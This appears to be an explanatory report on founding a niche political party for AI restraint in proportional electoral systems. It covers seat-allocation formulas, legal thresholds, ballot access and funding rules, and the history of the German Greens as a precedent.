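# Niche and single-issue parties as vehicles for AI restraint in proportional electoral systems

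## What is a niche party, and what would one for AI restraint be?

A niche party competes mainly on an issue that larger parties neglect and that falls outside the economic contest between left and right. Green parties are the familiar example. Where electoral rules give parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, niche parties have entered parliament with a few per cent of the vote. AI restraint (policies that slow, cap, pause or ban the development of the most capable AI systems) looks like an issue that needs such a party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, yet voters who want AI slowed have no obvious party to choose.

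American politics shows the gap. President Trump favours building at full speed, while the Democrats, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), call the issue urgent without agreeing on what to do about it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders, an independent senator, as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that can match or outdo people across most mental work. Kuperman's *The case for a pro AI safety political party in the US* proposes founding a party, but few electoral systems are harder for new parties than the American one. The prospects are better in countries with proportional elections, and judging them requires a few terms from political science.

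### Niche, single-issue and mainstream parties

The idea of a niche party comes from Meguid (2005), *Competition Between Unequals*. As Kernecker and Wagner (2018) summarise her definition in *Niche parties in Latin America*, a niche party rejects the old class-based division of politics and stresses a limited set of issues that go beyond the left-right dimension. Later scholars used a simpler definition that is easier to apply across countries, in which a niche party concentrates on a few issues that its competitors ignore.

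A single-issue party is the narrowest kind of niche party, one whose programme and appeal rest almost entirely on one issue. Norway's Patient Focus, for example, campaigns for a bigger hospital in the northern municipality of Alta. Writers do not always distinguish between the two terms; Meguid (2008) applies both to green, radical-right and regional-nationalist parties. The distinction is still useful because a Green party with a tax policy and a foreign policy has a much broader programme than Patient Focus. A mainstream party is a large, established party that regularly leads governments or expects to, such as the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats in Germany.

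These categories overlap. The UK Independence Party began with one demand, that Britain leave the European Union, and later took on other policies. Kernecker and Wagner point out that a Green party is a niche party only where the other parties comparatively neglect the environment, so it can lose its niche without changing its manifesto. A niche party can also grow large. The French Front National won less than 1% of the vote per legislative election in its first decade. By 1997 it had reached 14.9% on its anti-immigration programme, and it went on to overtake the Communists as the third party in France (Meguid 2008, *The Niche Party Phenomenon*).

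For this reason, many researchers now treat "nicheness" as a matter of degree, something a party can gain or lose over time. A party doesn't have to be small to count as niche. Kernecker and Wagner found that niche parties in 18 Latin American countries were not necessarily smaller, younger or more extreme than their rivals.

A party for AI restraint would probably start with close to a single issue but soon need positions on others, such as housing. Luypaert (2025), in *Navigating new realities*, studied 47 parties in ten established democracies from 1986 onwards and measured how much of each manifesto covered the party's core issue and how much covered everything else. Niche parties were more likely than mainstream ones to shift towards secondary issues, and their shifts were larger. The study covers parties that lasted long enough to publish a series of manifestos, so its findings may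 not apply to those that died early.

Whether an AI restraint party would count as a niche party depends on its rivals. If the mainstream parties seriously took up AI restraint, the party would no longer be niche, and its founders might well consider that a success.

### Two ways of turning votes into seats

Under proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. In the Netherlands, which elects its 150-member lower house this way, a party with 4% of the vote can expect about six seats. Many countries also set a legal threshold, a minimum share of the vote that a party must usually reach to win any seats.

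Under first-past-the-post, the system used in the United Kingdom, Canada and most American elections, each district elects the one candidate with the most votes. A party with 4% support in every district wins no seats, and a party with 15% in every district probably wins none either, because another party's candidate comes first in each. Some voters who prefer the small party expect this and vote for a larger one that has a chance. A small party can still win seats if its supporters live close together, as regional nationalists often do, but people worried about AI are not concentrated in one region.

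### Salience and ownership

A party's demand can be popular without winning the party votes. Two other things also matter, and the example of a local hospital illustrates both.

**Issue salience** is the weight that voters or parties give an issue when they choose or campaign. Suppose a town's hospital is short of beds, and nearly everyone wants it to be bigger but votes on taxes and schools. If the maternity ward then closes and the hospital dominates the next election, the issue's salience has risen even though opinion about the hospital hasn't changed. **Issue ownership** is the public's habit of seeing one party as the most committed or competent on an issue. If one party has petitioned outside the hospital every Saturday for ten years, the townspeople will think of it as the hospital party, and a rival that takes up the cause a month before polling day will struggle to be believed.

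Meguid argued in 2005 that established parties can fight newcomers by raising or lowering an issue's salience and by shifting its ownership. Older theories of party competition considered only how parties moved their positions closer to voters or further away. A small party with a popular position can therefore fail because few people vote on the issue, or because voters trust a bigger party more on it.

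In the United States, at least, neither party seems to own the issue of AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure whom to trust, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Three polls within about a month differed on which party was ahead. Rothschild reported a New York Times/Siena poll with the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, Labow had the Democrats ahead by 23% to 21%, and Navigator Research gave the Democrats a nine-point lead. Only 18% of respondents in the Times poll chose neither party, so the wording of the question probably matters a good deal.

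Not all of this reflects demand for a new party. Some of the people who answer "neither" have no strong view, and others want AI built faster, since the question is only who would best "handle" it. But no party has yet spent ten years of weekends campaigning on the issue.

### What the party would ask for

AI restraint means limiting how powerful AI systems become or how fast companies develop them, whereas most of what governments call AI regulation concerns how people use AI, such as whether an employer may let software sift job applicants or whether a fake video must carry a label. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and attaches duties to others according to risk. It also requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which comes closer to restraint, but it sets no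 limit on how capable a model may be. As a rough test, a rule is not restraint if every company could obey it and still build more powerful systems at the same speed.

Several demands pass that test, and campaigners have already drafted most of them in a form that a manifesto could borrow.

The mildest form of restraint is licensing. The *Founding Statement* of the AI Safety Voter Alliance, a British civic group tied to no party, calls for formal licences for advanced systems and strict tracking and auditing of compute, the computing power used to build and run them. A licence restrains development only if the authority can refuse it, so the group wants regulators to have the power to halt unsafe development while they investigate. It also asks for mandatory caps on compute once systems come near dangerous levels of capability. Its other demands include legal liability for harm and published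 summaries of safety tests, but these are ordinary regulation, and a party could campaign for them without slowing AI development.

The campaign group PauseAI goes further in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, calling for a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. The treaty matters because if one country paused alone, the others could continue. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's British branch wants an international agency to oversee the pause and thinks it could be enforced because so few companies make the necessary chips.

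In a small European country, the party's programme would be mostly international, because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese and a parliament like the Dutch or Swedish one cannot stop them. The party could ask its own government to pursue diplomacy, regulate data centres at home, and control what the country supplies to the AI industry. The Netherlands has more bargaining power than most countries because ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips there.

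The strictest demand is a ban on superintelligence, and its effect depends heavily on the wording. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported on a public statement that would keep a prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The American bill would make the ban permanent. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would also pause advanced development until a federal regulator has safety rules in place, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a wide definition that covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily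 modify to do so. A party that copied this definition would have to say whether it covers systems already on sale.

The signatories of the public statement ranged from Steve Bannon on the right to Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. This is some evidence that AI restraint lies outside the left-right contest, as a niche party's issue should. But the fit is imperfect, because many people's first worry about AI is their job, and the left and the right have had positions on jobs for a century.

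### Winning seats, or moving the others

Otjes (2012), in *Imitating the newcomer*, a study of how Dutch parties respond to new ones, distinguishes two kinds of success. Electoral success means votes, seats and perhaps office. Programmatic success means that established parties change their policies because the new party exists. Otjes illustrates the difference with a scene from the American television drama *The West Wing*, in which a presidential candidate angers his campaign manager by saying that he does not expect to win and is running to push education up the agenda. Otjes observes that researchers have long said programmatic success matters but have mostly measured electoral success.

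Programmatic success is weaker when established parties talk more about a new party's issue but promote their own proposals, and stronger when they adopt its position. The difference is unusually sharp for AI restraint, because a government could respond to a new party by talking about AI every week and announcing a national plan for more data centres. This would give the issue attention but move policy away from restraint. Wagner, in *Niche parties and party competition*, describes the strategic aims of niche parties in similar terms, as politicisation (getting an issue into political competition) and contagion (getting other parties to adopt the party's stance).

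Some politicians openly claim programmatic success. Marianne Thieme, co-founder of the Dutch Party for the Animals, told the lower house in 2019 that she was proud to have moved the protection of animals, nature and the environment much higher up the political agenda, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service.

The two aims overlap, because other parties have no reason to change position if the new party doesn't threaten their votes. The aims can also conflict. An established party that gives the issue more attention may be trying to take ownership of it, and if that works, the new party gets its policy but loses its voters. Founders who care most about seats will dread this outcome, but those who care most about AI should presumably welcome it, provided the larger party is sincere.

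### Why Greens, Pirates and animal-rights parties

No AI-restraint party has a long electoral record, so the evidence has to come from similar parties. Radical-right and regionalist parties are also niche parties, and the radical right has been the more successful at the polls, but they draw support from national identity or a particular territory, and AI restraint has neither. Three other party families are closer comparisons.

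An AI-restraint party would ask voters to accept limits on a profitable industry to prevent harm that lies partly in the future, much as Green parties did. But the Greens grew out of existing movements. Otjes gives the example of Agalev, the Flemish green party, whose founders came from a progressive Catholic social movement and had no background in party politics. Such a movement supplies candidates, members and people to deliver leaflets. The movement to pause AI is young and poor by comparison. Its British branch has run on about £100,000 a year and has funding only until mid-2026, though attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months.

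Pirate parties, which campaigned on copyright, privacy and freedom online, are the obvious precedent for a party about digital technology. The German one illustrates the salience problem, since it formed before many voters cared about its subject and drew real notice only once internet regulation became a public argument. But the comparison can mislead, because the Pirates mostly wanted the state and the copyright industry to leave the internet alone. An AI-restraint party would want the state to step in and stop something, which may well put off people who liked the Pirates' message.

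Animal-rights parties show that a very narrow appeal can win parliamentary seats. The Dutch Party for the Animals' *Worldlog 6 maart 2017* (2017) calls the party the first for "non-humans" elected to any national parliament. Its intended beneficiaries cannot vote, and neither can some of those AI restraint would benefit. The AI Safety Voter Alliance says it must act for future generations, who cannot speak up for their own safety. But living voters also have jobs and lives at stake in AI and need no altruism to support restraint, so the comparison may be too pessimistic in this respect. Animal-rights campaigners do have the advantage of being able to show people film of a slaughterhouse, whereas the worst of what AI restraint is meant to prevent has not happened and so cannot be filmed.

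## How many votes does a small party need to win a seat?

At the Dutch election of October 2025, a party needed 70,480 votes to enter the lower house. In Germany eight months earlier, a party needed about 2.48 million. Both countries use proportional representation, and Germany's larger electorate explains only part of the gap, because a party there needed one voter in 20, compared with one in 150 in the Netherlands.

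*Electoral Systems* (Lijphart, 2012) describes electoral systems by seven attributes. The three that matter most to a small party are the formula that turns votes into seats, the district magnitude (the number of seats a district fills, written M) and the legal threshold.

### From votes to seats

In a list system, each party offers a list of candidates and voters choose between the lists. Officials use each party's vote total to work out how many seats it has won, then fill those seats from its list.

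The Dutch calculation is fairly easy to follow because the whole country is one district. The official record, Staatscourant's *Model P 22-1, Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag* (2025), shows each step. Officials divided the 10,571,990 valid votes by the 150 seats, which gave a quota of just under 70,480. Each party received one seat for every full quota, which filled 139 seats. For the other 11, officials divided each party's votes by one more than the number of seats it already held, gave a seat to the party with the highest result, and repeated the calculation until no seats were left.

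The farmers' party BBB had 279,916 votes and three full seats. Dividing its votes by four, one more than its number of full seats, gave 69,979, which was enough for a fourth seat. Volt, a pan-European party, had 116,468 votes and one full seat. Dividing its votes by two gave 58,234, which was too low for a second seat. The Socialist Party won three seats with 199,585 votes, or about 66,500 votes per seat, while Volt won only one seat with almost twice that many.

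Many countries use the D'Hondt method instead of a quota. Officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the seats go to the highest results. Suppose an AI-restraint party wins 6% of the 100,000 votes in a district with ten seats. The winning figures are in bold.

| Party | Votes ÷ 1 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 5 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **34,000** | **17,000** | **11,333** | **8,500** | 6,800 | 4 |
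| B | **27,000** | **13,500** | **9,000** | 6,750 | 5,400 | 3 |
| C | **19,000** | **9,500** | 6,333 | 4,750 | 3,800 | 2 |
| D | **14,000** | 7,000 | 4,667 | 3,500 | 2,800 | 1 |
| AI restraint | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0 |

Party A takes the first seat with 34,000 votes, and its total is then halved to 17,000 for the next round. B and C take the second and third seats, A takes the fourth, and D takes the fifth. A also wins the tenth seat, with its total by then reduced to 8,500. The AI-restraint party wins no seats, and would need just over 8,500 votes to win one if its rivals' votes stayed the same. Similarly, in Lijphart's six-seat example, three parties win three, two and one seats, and the fourth wins none.

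The same 6% would win a seat under two other common formulas. The Sainte-Laguë method divides each party's votes by 1, 3, 5 and so on, so a large party's quotient falls faster as it wins seats, and the small party takes the ninth seat. The largest-remainder method uses a quota, here 10,000 votes per seat. Full quotas fill seven seats, and the last three go to the parties with the most leftover votes. The small party's 6,000 votes are the third-largest remainder, so it wins one of those seats. Party A gets one seat fewer in both cases.

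### Why large districts help

Changing the number of seats in a district can matter more than changing the formula. If the invented district had 15 seats, the AI-restraint party would win the last one under D'Hondt with the same number of votes.

Under D'Hondt, a party with more than 1/(M+1) of the vote in a district with M seats is certain to win a seat, however its rivals' votes are divided. If it won nothing, its rivals would have taken all M seats, each with at least as many votes per seat as the small party's whole vote. Together they would have at least M times its vote, and adding the party's own share would bring the total to more than 100%, which is impossible. Political scientists call 1/(M+1) the threshold of exclusion because it is the highest share with which a party can still win no seats.

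A party can win a seat with less than the threshold of exclusion if the remaining votes are split among its rivals in its favor. In a ten-seat district that threshold is 9.1%, but with eight parties competing and a lot of luck, 5.9% could be enough. Researchers often use Lijphart's effective threshold, 75%/(M+1), as a single figure. According to Trinity College Dublin, it lies roughly midway between the lowest share that could win a seat and the highest that could fail to. It is an approximation, and crossing it does not guarantee a seat.

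| Seats in the district (M) | Threshold of exclusion, 1/(M+1) | Effective threshold, 75%/(M+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |
| 6 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 48 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Both formulas describe one district. The threshold for a whole country is lower, since a party needs to win a seat in only one district and its support always varies between them. One refinement therefore divides the effective threshold by the square root of the number of districts. Portugal has 22 districts averaging about ten seats, so its national threshold is about 1.4%, compared with 6.6% for the average district alone. But the refinement probably underestimates the share needed by a party whose supporters are spread evenly across the country, as those of an AI-restraint party might be. In Portugal, such a party would have to rely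 on Lisbon, which has 48 seats.

### Winning on second preferences

Most Australian upper houses are also proportional, but their voters rank parties or candidates. To win a seat, a candidate needs a Droop quota, which is the number of votes divided by M+1, rounded up to the next whole vote. In a normal Senate election each state chooses six senators, so the quota is about 14.3%, or just over a seventh of the vote, which at most six candidates can each hold. The D'Hondt threshold of exclusion is the same fraction for much the same reason.

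A micro-party rarely starts with the 14.3% of votes that makes up a quota, but it can gain votes from other candidates. When a candidate has more votes than the quota, the surplus passes to those voters' next choices. If nobody has a quota, officials eliminate the candidate in last place and pass on those votes in the same way. A party that starts on 3% can overtake one that starts on 8% if enough voters ranked it second or third.

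For decades, Australian voting rules made it easier for very small parties to win seats. A voter could mark one party and let its registered ranking direct their later preferences, so these parties agreed to rank each other highly. In 2013 the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a Senate seat in Victoria with about 0.5% of first preferences. The record probably belongs to the Daylight Saving Party, a single-issue party that won a seat in Western Australia's parliament in 2021 with 98 first-preference votes.

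The Senate dropped these registered rankings in 2016 and Western Australia followed in 2021, which makes such wins far less likely. Western Australia also merged its regions into one district of 37 seats, with a quota of 2.6%. An AI-restraint party that many voters ranked second would still gain something from transfers, whereas second choices don't count in a list system.

### Legal thresholds

In most of the countries where a new party might run, the legal threshold requires more votes than the seat-allocation formula alone would. The vote figures below for Sweden, Norway, Germany, New Zealand, Portugal and the German European election are rounded.

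| Election | Seats and districts | Legal threshold | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | 150 in one district | One full quota (0.67%) | 70,480 |
| Denmark, 2026 | 135 in ten districts, 40 top-up | 2%, a district seat, or a regional test | 71,353 |
| Sweden, 2026 | 349, mostly in 29 districts | 4%, or 12% in one district | 270,000 |
| Norway, 2025 | 150 in 19 districts, 19 top-up | 4%, for top-up seats only | 130,000 |
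| Germany, 2025 | 630, shared out nationally | 5%, or three district wins | 2,480,000 |
| New Zealand, 2023 | 120, shared out nationally | 5%, or one district win | 143,000 |
| Portugal, 2025 | 230 in 22 districts | None | 25,000 in Lisbon |
| European Parliament, Netherlands, 2024 | 31 in one district | One full quota (3.2%) | 201,039 |
| European Parliament, Germany, 2024 | 96 in one district | None | 230,000 |

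Top-up seats, allocated after the district seats, bring each party's total into line with its national vote. Danmarks Statistik's *Opgørelse af folketingsvalget den 24. marts 2026* (2026) records that the Citizens' Party won no district seats, but its 75,928 votes, 2.1% of the total, entitled it to 3.7 seats, which the largest-remainder method rounded up to four. The party cleared the 2% threshold by only 4,575 votes, but it would have qualified even below that threshold because it also passed the regional test, which requires at least the average number of votes per district seat in two of Denmark's three regions.

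IEP Berlin's *Wahlmonitor* (2026) classes the Citizens' Party and the Alternative as single-issue parties, the first for civil rights and the second for climate. Each won between 2% and 3% of the vote. In Sweden, neither would have won a seat with that share unless it had 12% in some district, an exception that is set out in the Swedish Election Authority's *Distribution of seats* (2026) and only helps a party with a regional base. In September 2026, all the parties outside the Swedish parliament together won 1.58% of the vote, according to the Authority's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag and regional and municipal* (2026).

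In Norway, a party that falls below the 4% threshold still keeps any district seat it wins. Patient Focus, a party from Alta that campaigned on hospital services, entered parliament this way in 2021 with about 5,000 votes, nearly all from one northern county.

The harshest recent near miss was in Germany, where the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a new left-wing party with conservative views on migration, won 4.98% of the vote in February 2025. On the official count it was about 9,500 votes short of the 5% threshold, so its nearly 2.5 million votes won no seats. At 5%, it would have had more than 30 members. A high threshold therefore makes the first election much riskier but gives a party that passes it a proper parliamentary group, whereas a Dutch newcomer may have one member to cover every debate. Some sympathetic voters will also vote for someone else if they expect the party to miss the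 threshold.

### The unfinished European threshold

European elections attract small parties because several large countries treat the whole nation as one district. The European Parliament lists ten member states with a 5% threshold, five with lower ones and twelve with none. The twelve include Germany, whose Constitutional Court struck down a 5% threshold in 2011 and a 3% one in 2014. As a result, about 0.6% of the German vote was enough for a seat in 2024.

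The rules for European Parliament elections may change in Germany and Spain. In 2018 the EU's governments agreed on a compulsory minimum threshold of between 2% and 5% in list-system constituencies with more than 35 seats. In practice this would affect those two countries, because France, Italy and Poland already have thresholds of 4% or more. Germany ratified the decision in March 2024, as EIPA's *The Long Delay in the Application of the 2018 Reform* recounts, a month after its Constitutional Court cleared the way. The decision still isn't in force because every member state must ratify it and Spain has not. In January 2026 the Parliament's rapporteur complained in the European Parliament's *European Electoral Act* that Spain was the only country holding it up.

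Spain has not ratified the threshold rule because of the Basque Nationalist Party, which ran in a coalition that won 1.63% in the last European election and would have lost its seat under a 2% threshold. According to European Newsroom, the party backed Pedro Sánchez as prime minister in 2023 on condition that Spain would not ratify without its agreement. But Sánchez lost the election of 29 November 2026. Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats* (2026) gives the People's Party and Vox 185 of the 350 seats on the preliminary count, so the next government may not need Basque votes. If Spain ratifies and Germany then sets a 2% threshold, a German party would need about 800,000 votes at 2024 turnout, more than three times as many as it took to win a seat that year. Spain's decision therefore matters to anyone planning an AI-restraint party around the 2029 European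 election.

### Getting on the ballot, and getting paid

Before any of this arithmetic applies, a party has to qualify for the ballot. In the Netherlands this is cheap. A party without a seat pays a deposit of €11,250, which it gets back if it reaches 75% of the quota, as the Municipality of Heerlen's *Standing as a candidate for elections to the House of Representatives* explains. It also needs at least 30 declarations of support in each electoral district, according to NL Times, or roughly 600 across the country. (These 20 districts matter for the paperwork but not for sharing out seats.)

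Twenty-seven lists cleared these hurdles in 2025, and twelve won no seats. Those twelve received about 150,000 votes in total, and only two received more than 20,000. One of the two, the left-wing party BIJ1, received 40,360 votes, too few even to recover its deposit. A Dutch AI-restraint party could therefore get on the ballot with a few weeks' work, but winning a seat would be harder.

Denmark requires new parties to show more support before the election. They must collect declarations from about 20,000 voters, well over a quarter of the votes needed to pass the 2% threshold in 2026. Eleven of the twelve parties on the ballot that year qualified automatically because they already had seats in parliament, and only the Citizens' Party qualified through declarations. Germany requires parties outside parliament to collect up to 2,000 signatures in each state where they want to run, but only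 4,000 for a national list in a European election.

To register in New Zealand, a party needs 500 paying members. Registration also takes time because the Electoral Commission checks the party's membership and consults the public on its name and logo (*Another party applies to register*, 2026). The last day for the commission to register a party for the 2026 election was 6 August.

A more practical obstacle in Sweden is the cost of printing ballot papers, because each party has its own. Under the election law in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the state pays for a party's papers in a parliamentary election if the party wins more than 1% of the national vote, or did so at either of the previous two elections. A first-time party therefore has to order its papers without knowing whether it will have to pay for them.

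The threshold for public funding varies widely between countries. A Danish party needs only 1,000 votes to receive a subsidy for each vote. Germany funds parties that win at least 0.5% of the vote in a federal or European election, which was about 250,000 votes in 2025, but never gives a party more than it raises itself. Portugal funds parties that win 50,000 votes, even if they don't win a seat. Sweden gives general support to parties without seats if they win at least 2.5% of the vote. The Netherlands funds only parties with a seat in parliament and at least 1,000 members, so a party campaigning for its first seat gets nothing. New Zealand has no regular subsidy for party organisations.

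These rules affect how long a party can survive without winning seats. A German AI-restraint party with 1% of the vote would be far from entering parliament but could receive public money until the next election, whereas a Dutch one with 0.6% would have to rely on donations.

### Does a first seat bring more votes?

A party that enters parliament gains staff, speaking time and better access to reporters. These should help it do better at the next election, but simply comparing parties that entered parliament with those that didn't can't show this, because the ones that entered were usually more popular to begin with.

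Three political scientists got round the problem with a regression discontinuity design, which here meant comparing parties that narrowly passed a threshold with parties that narrowly missed it. They collected election results from countries that had used a national legal threshold at some point between 1946 and 2011. In Sweden, where the threshold is 4%, a party with 4.1% and one with 3.9% are probably much alike, and something close to luck decides which one enters. If the first then does clearly better at the next election, its seats are the likely reason. About a fifth of the parties below a threshold had got in anyway, for example by winning a district, so the researchers adjusted for this by using the threshold to predict which parties entered.

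The main estimate is that entering parliament raised a party's vote share at the next election by 2.2 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. Among parties within 1.2 points of the threshold, the gain was at least 1.5 points, though this estimate is less certain. Parties that gave up after a defeat dropped out of the comparison, so the true benefit may be larger.

In one of the study's own checks, parties that narrowly got in had done about three points worse at the previous election than those that narrowly missed, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from comparing rising parties with declining ones. In the narrower group, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

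For an AI-restraint party, the split between old and new democracies matters more. In newer democracies, the gain from entering parliament was about 3.5 points. In countries that had been democratic since the Second World War, including Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, it was 0.7 points with a standard error of about one, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Entering parliament also did not clearly help parties in these countries survive longer. This is probably because voters in older democracies already know their parties, so a few seats change fewer minds. The result covers all kinds of parties near the threshold, most of them not single-issue newcomers, and it doesn't rule out a modest gain. But founders in the Netherlands or Denmark can't count on a first seat to help them win more.

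## How did Green parties turn a protest movement into seats and law?

On 15 April 2023 Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors, fifty years after farmers and students began a campaign against one planned for the country's south-west. In between, activists founded the Green party, which entered parliament and later joined a government that agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy. An AI-restraint party would be attempting something similar, since the Greens also began by opposing an industry that every large party supported. But the Greens needed far more time than many supporters of AI restraint think they have. The Greens were also in opposition when a conservative government passed the law that closed most of the reactors.

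### From a building site to a party

West Germany's two main parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Christian Democrats, both supported nuclear power. A 1956 SPD resolution described it as a potential blessing for hundreds of millions of people. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history of the Energiewende*, serious resistance began in 1973 at Wyhl, a wine-country village near the French and Swiss borders. Local winegrowers, joined by activists from the university city of Freiburg, occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police removed them by force in front of television cameras, and the protesters then fought the utility in court until it gave up.

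Similar groups formed near other nuclear sites. Their members included housewives and parish pastors as well as students, and many taught themselves about nuclear technology. A 1,300-page critical study of nuclear plants sold 640,000 copies. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, Klaus Traube, an engineer who had held senior posts in the industry, changed sides and supplied the movement with inside knowledge.

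But after Wyhl, the movement mostly lost. It could bring tens of thousands of people to a demonstration but could not beat the industry in parliament or the courts, so many activists concluded that they needed a party. In the late 1970s they ran "green" and "alternative" lists in local elections and won seats, and in January 1980 they founded a national party. Feminists and peace campaigners joined them. Petra Kelly, one of the party's best-known figures, called it the "anti-party party", according to DW's *Germany's Green party*.

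The Greens won 1.5% of the vote and no seats at the 1980 federal election. But Germany refunded the campaign costs of any party with more than 0.5%, which helped the Greens build a national organisation without rich donors, as the textbook chapter *Green parties* explains. The 5% threshold also gave the many small green groups a reason to stay together. State parliaments were easier to enter, and in March 1982 the party won 11 of the 171 seats in Lower Saxony. A year later it entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The Federal Returning Officer's *Election to the 10th German Bundestag* records 2,167,431 votes, or 5.6%, and 28 seats.

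### Why a closed system can produce a party

Other countries had anti-nuclear movements too, and the best-known explanation of why they took different paths comes from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. A political opportunity structure is the features of a political system that help or hinder people with a new demand.

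Kitschelt asked how easily new demands can enter the political system, and how well the state can carry out the policies it adopts. A system is open if it has many parties, a parliament with some independence from the government, and workable ways of building a coalition behind a new cause. A state is strong if its administration is centralised, it has firm control over the economy, and its courts rarely obstruct its policies.

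| | Open to new demands | Closed to new demands |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | Sweden | France |
| Weak state | United States | West Germany |

Kitschelt expected campaigners to work through existing channels if the political system was open, but to confront a closed system and then try to change it. *Political Process Approach* (Honda 1997), a review of this research, gives the founding of green parties as an example of trying to change the system. West Germany's system was closed but weak, so protesters could obstruct nuclear policy but not change it. By 1984, the average delay among one group of reactors that Kitschelt tracked was 56 months in West Germany and 16 in France.

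One objection is that West Germany's political system was not really closed. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents of nuclear power made good use of the courts and the federal system. Kitschelt could reply that he counts both as signs of a weak state, but then his argument depends a good deal on how he classifies the evidence. Sweden is a harder case for him because its system was open, yet a Green party grew out of the campaign around its 1980 nuclear referendum and entered parliament in 1988. Honda adds that a fixed structure cannot explain why a movement grows and shrinks. Kolb studied 18 countries in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* and concluded that earlier researchers had overrated institutions because they left out public opinion and conflict within the elite.

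Kitschelt's argument is more convincing as an account of motive, because people have a strong reason to found a party when the existing ones won't listen. The Dutch lower house has 15 parties, and a campaigner for AI restraint can probably find a member in one of them who will raise the subject. Campaigners may therefore feel the least need for a new party in the countries where it could most easily win a seat.

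### Out of parliament and into government

In parliament, the Greens soon divided into *Realos*, who wanted to work with the SPD, and *Fundis*, who rejected such compromises. *Pressekonferenz von Otto Schily, Petra Kelly und Reiner Trampert (7. März 1983)*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows both camps at the press conference the day after the party's first success.

After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, radioactive dust drifted over West Germany, and the authorities took days to warn people against fresh milk and vegetables. According to Clean Energy Wire, a majority of Germans have opposed nuclear power since then, and the accident also turned the SPD against it. At the next election, in 1987, the Greens rose to 8.3% of the vote. The SPD already had an anti-nuclear minority, and one country's history can't show how much competition from the Greens contributed to the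 party's shift, so researchers have turned to statistical comparisons.

The western Greens lost all their seats in the December 1990 election. The election was about German reunification, but they campaigned on climate change, with a slogan saying that everyone else was talking about Germany while they talked about the weather. They won 4.8% in the former West Germany. For that election only, a party needed 5% in either the former West or the former East to win seats, and the Greens' eastern allies met that threshold and won eight. According to the Bundestag's *Wahlergebnisse auf Bundesebene* (2013), the two groups together won 2.35 million votes, just over 5% of the national total. If they had run as one party, the eastern result would have qualified the western Greens for seats too.

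Opinion on nuclear power had hardly moved before the German Greens' defeat in 1990, but the issue had become far less important to voters because they were preoccupied with reunification. A party with about 5% of the vote can't survive many elections like that. The defeat helped the Realos take control. They gave the party a more conventional organisation and a more moderate programme, and in 1993 it merged with the eastern Alliance 90.

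| Election | Vote share | Seats | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.5% | 0 | Outside parliament |
| 1983 | 5.6% | 28 | Opposition |
| 1987 | 8.3% | 44 | Opposition |
| 1990 | 5.0% (west and east) | 8 (all eastern) | Opposition |
| 1994 | 7.3% | 49 | Opposition |
| 1998 | 6.7% | 47 | Government |
| 2002 | 8.6% | 55 | Government |
| 2005 | 8.1% | 51 | Opposition |
| 2009 | 10.7% | 68 | Opposition |
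| 2013 | 8.4% | 63 | Opposition |
| 2017 | 8.9% | 67 | Opposition |
| 2021 | 14.8% | 118 | Government |
| 2025 | 11.6% | 85 | Opposition |

The Greens entered government in 1998 after losing votes. The SPD had won 298 of the 669 seats, and the Greens' 47 gave the two parties a majority. By then they had governed together in several states, and both wanted to end nuclear power, so the Greens did not have to persuade the SPD.

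### The deal with the power companies

The government reached an agreement with the utilities in June 2000. Each reactor could generate a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and would then close. A 2002 law made this binding and banned new reactors. The last reactor was due to close in the early 2020s. Only two of the 19 reactors closed before the Greens left office in 2005.

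Many activists felt betrayed, according to Clean Energy Wire. They had spent winter nights blocking nuclear waste transports to end nuclear power immediately, and they feared that such a long transition would give the utilities time to undo the deal under a conservative government. Jachnow's *What's Become of the German Greens*, a critique from the left, calls the agreement a "complete surrender" to the industry and blames the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, for also pushing through waste stores and a debt guarantee. But an immediate ban would probably have brought large compensation claims. After a later government shortened the reactors' lives, the state paid four companies about €2.4 billion.

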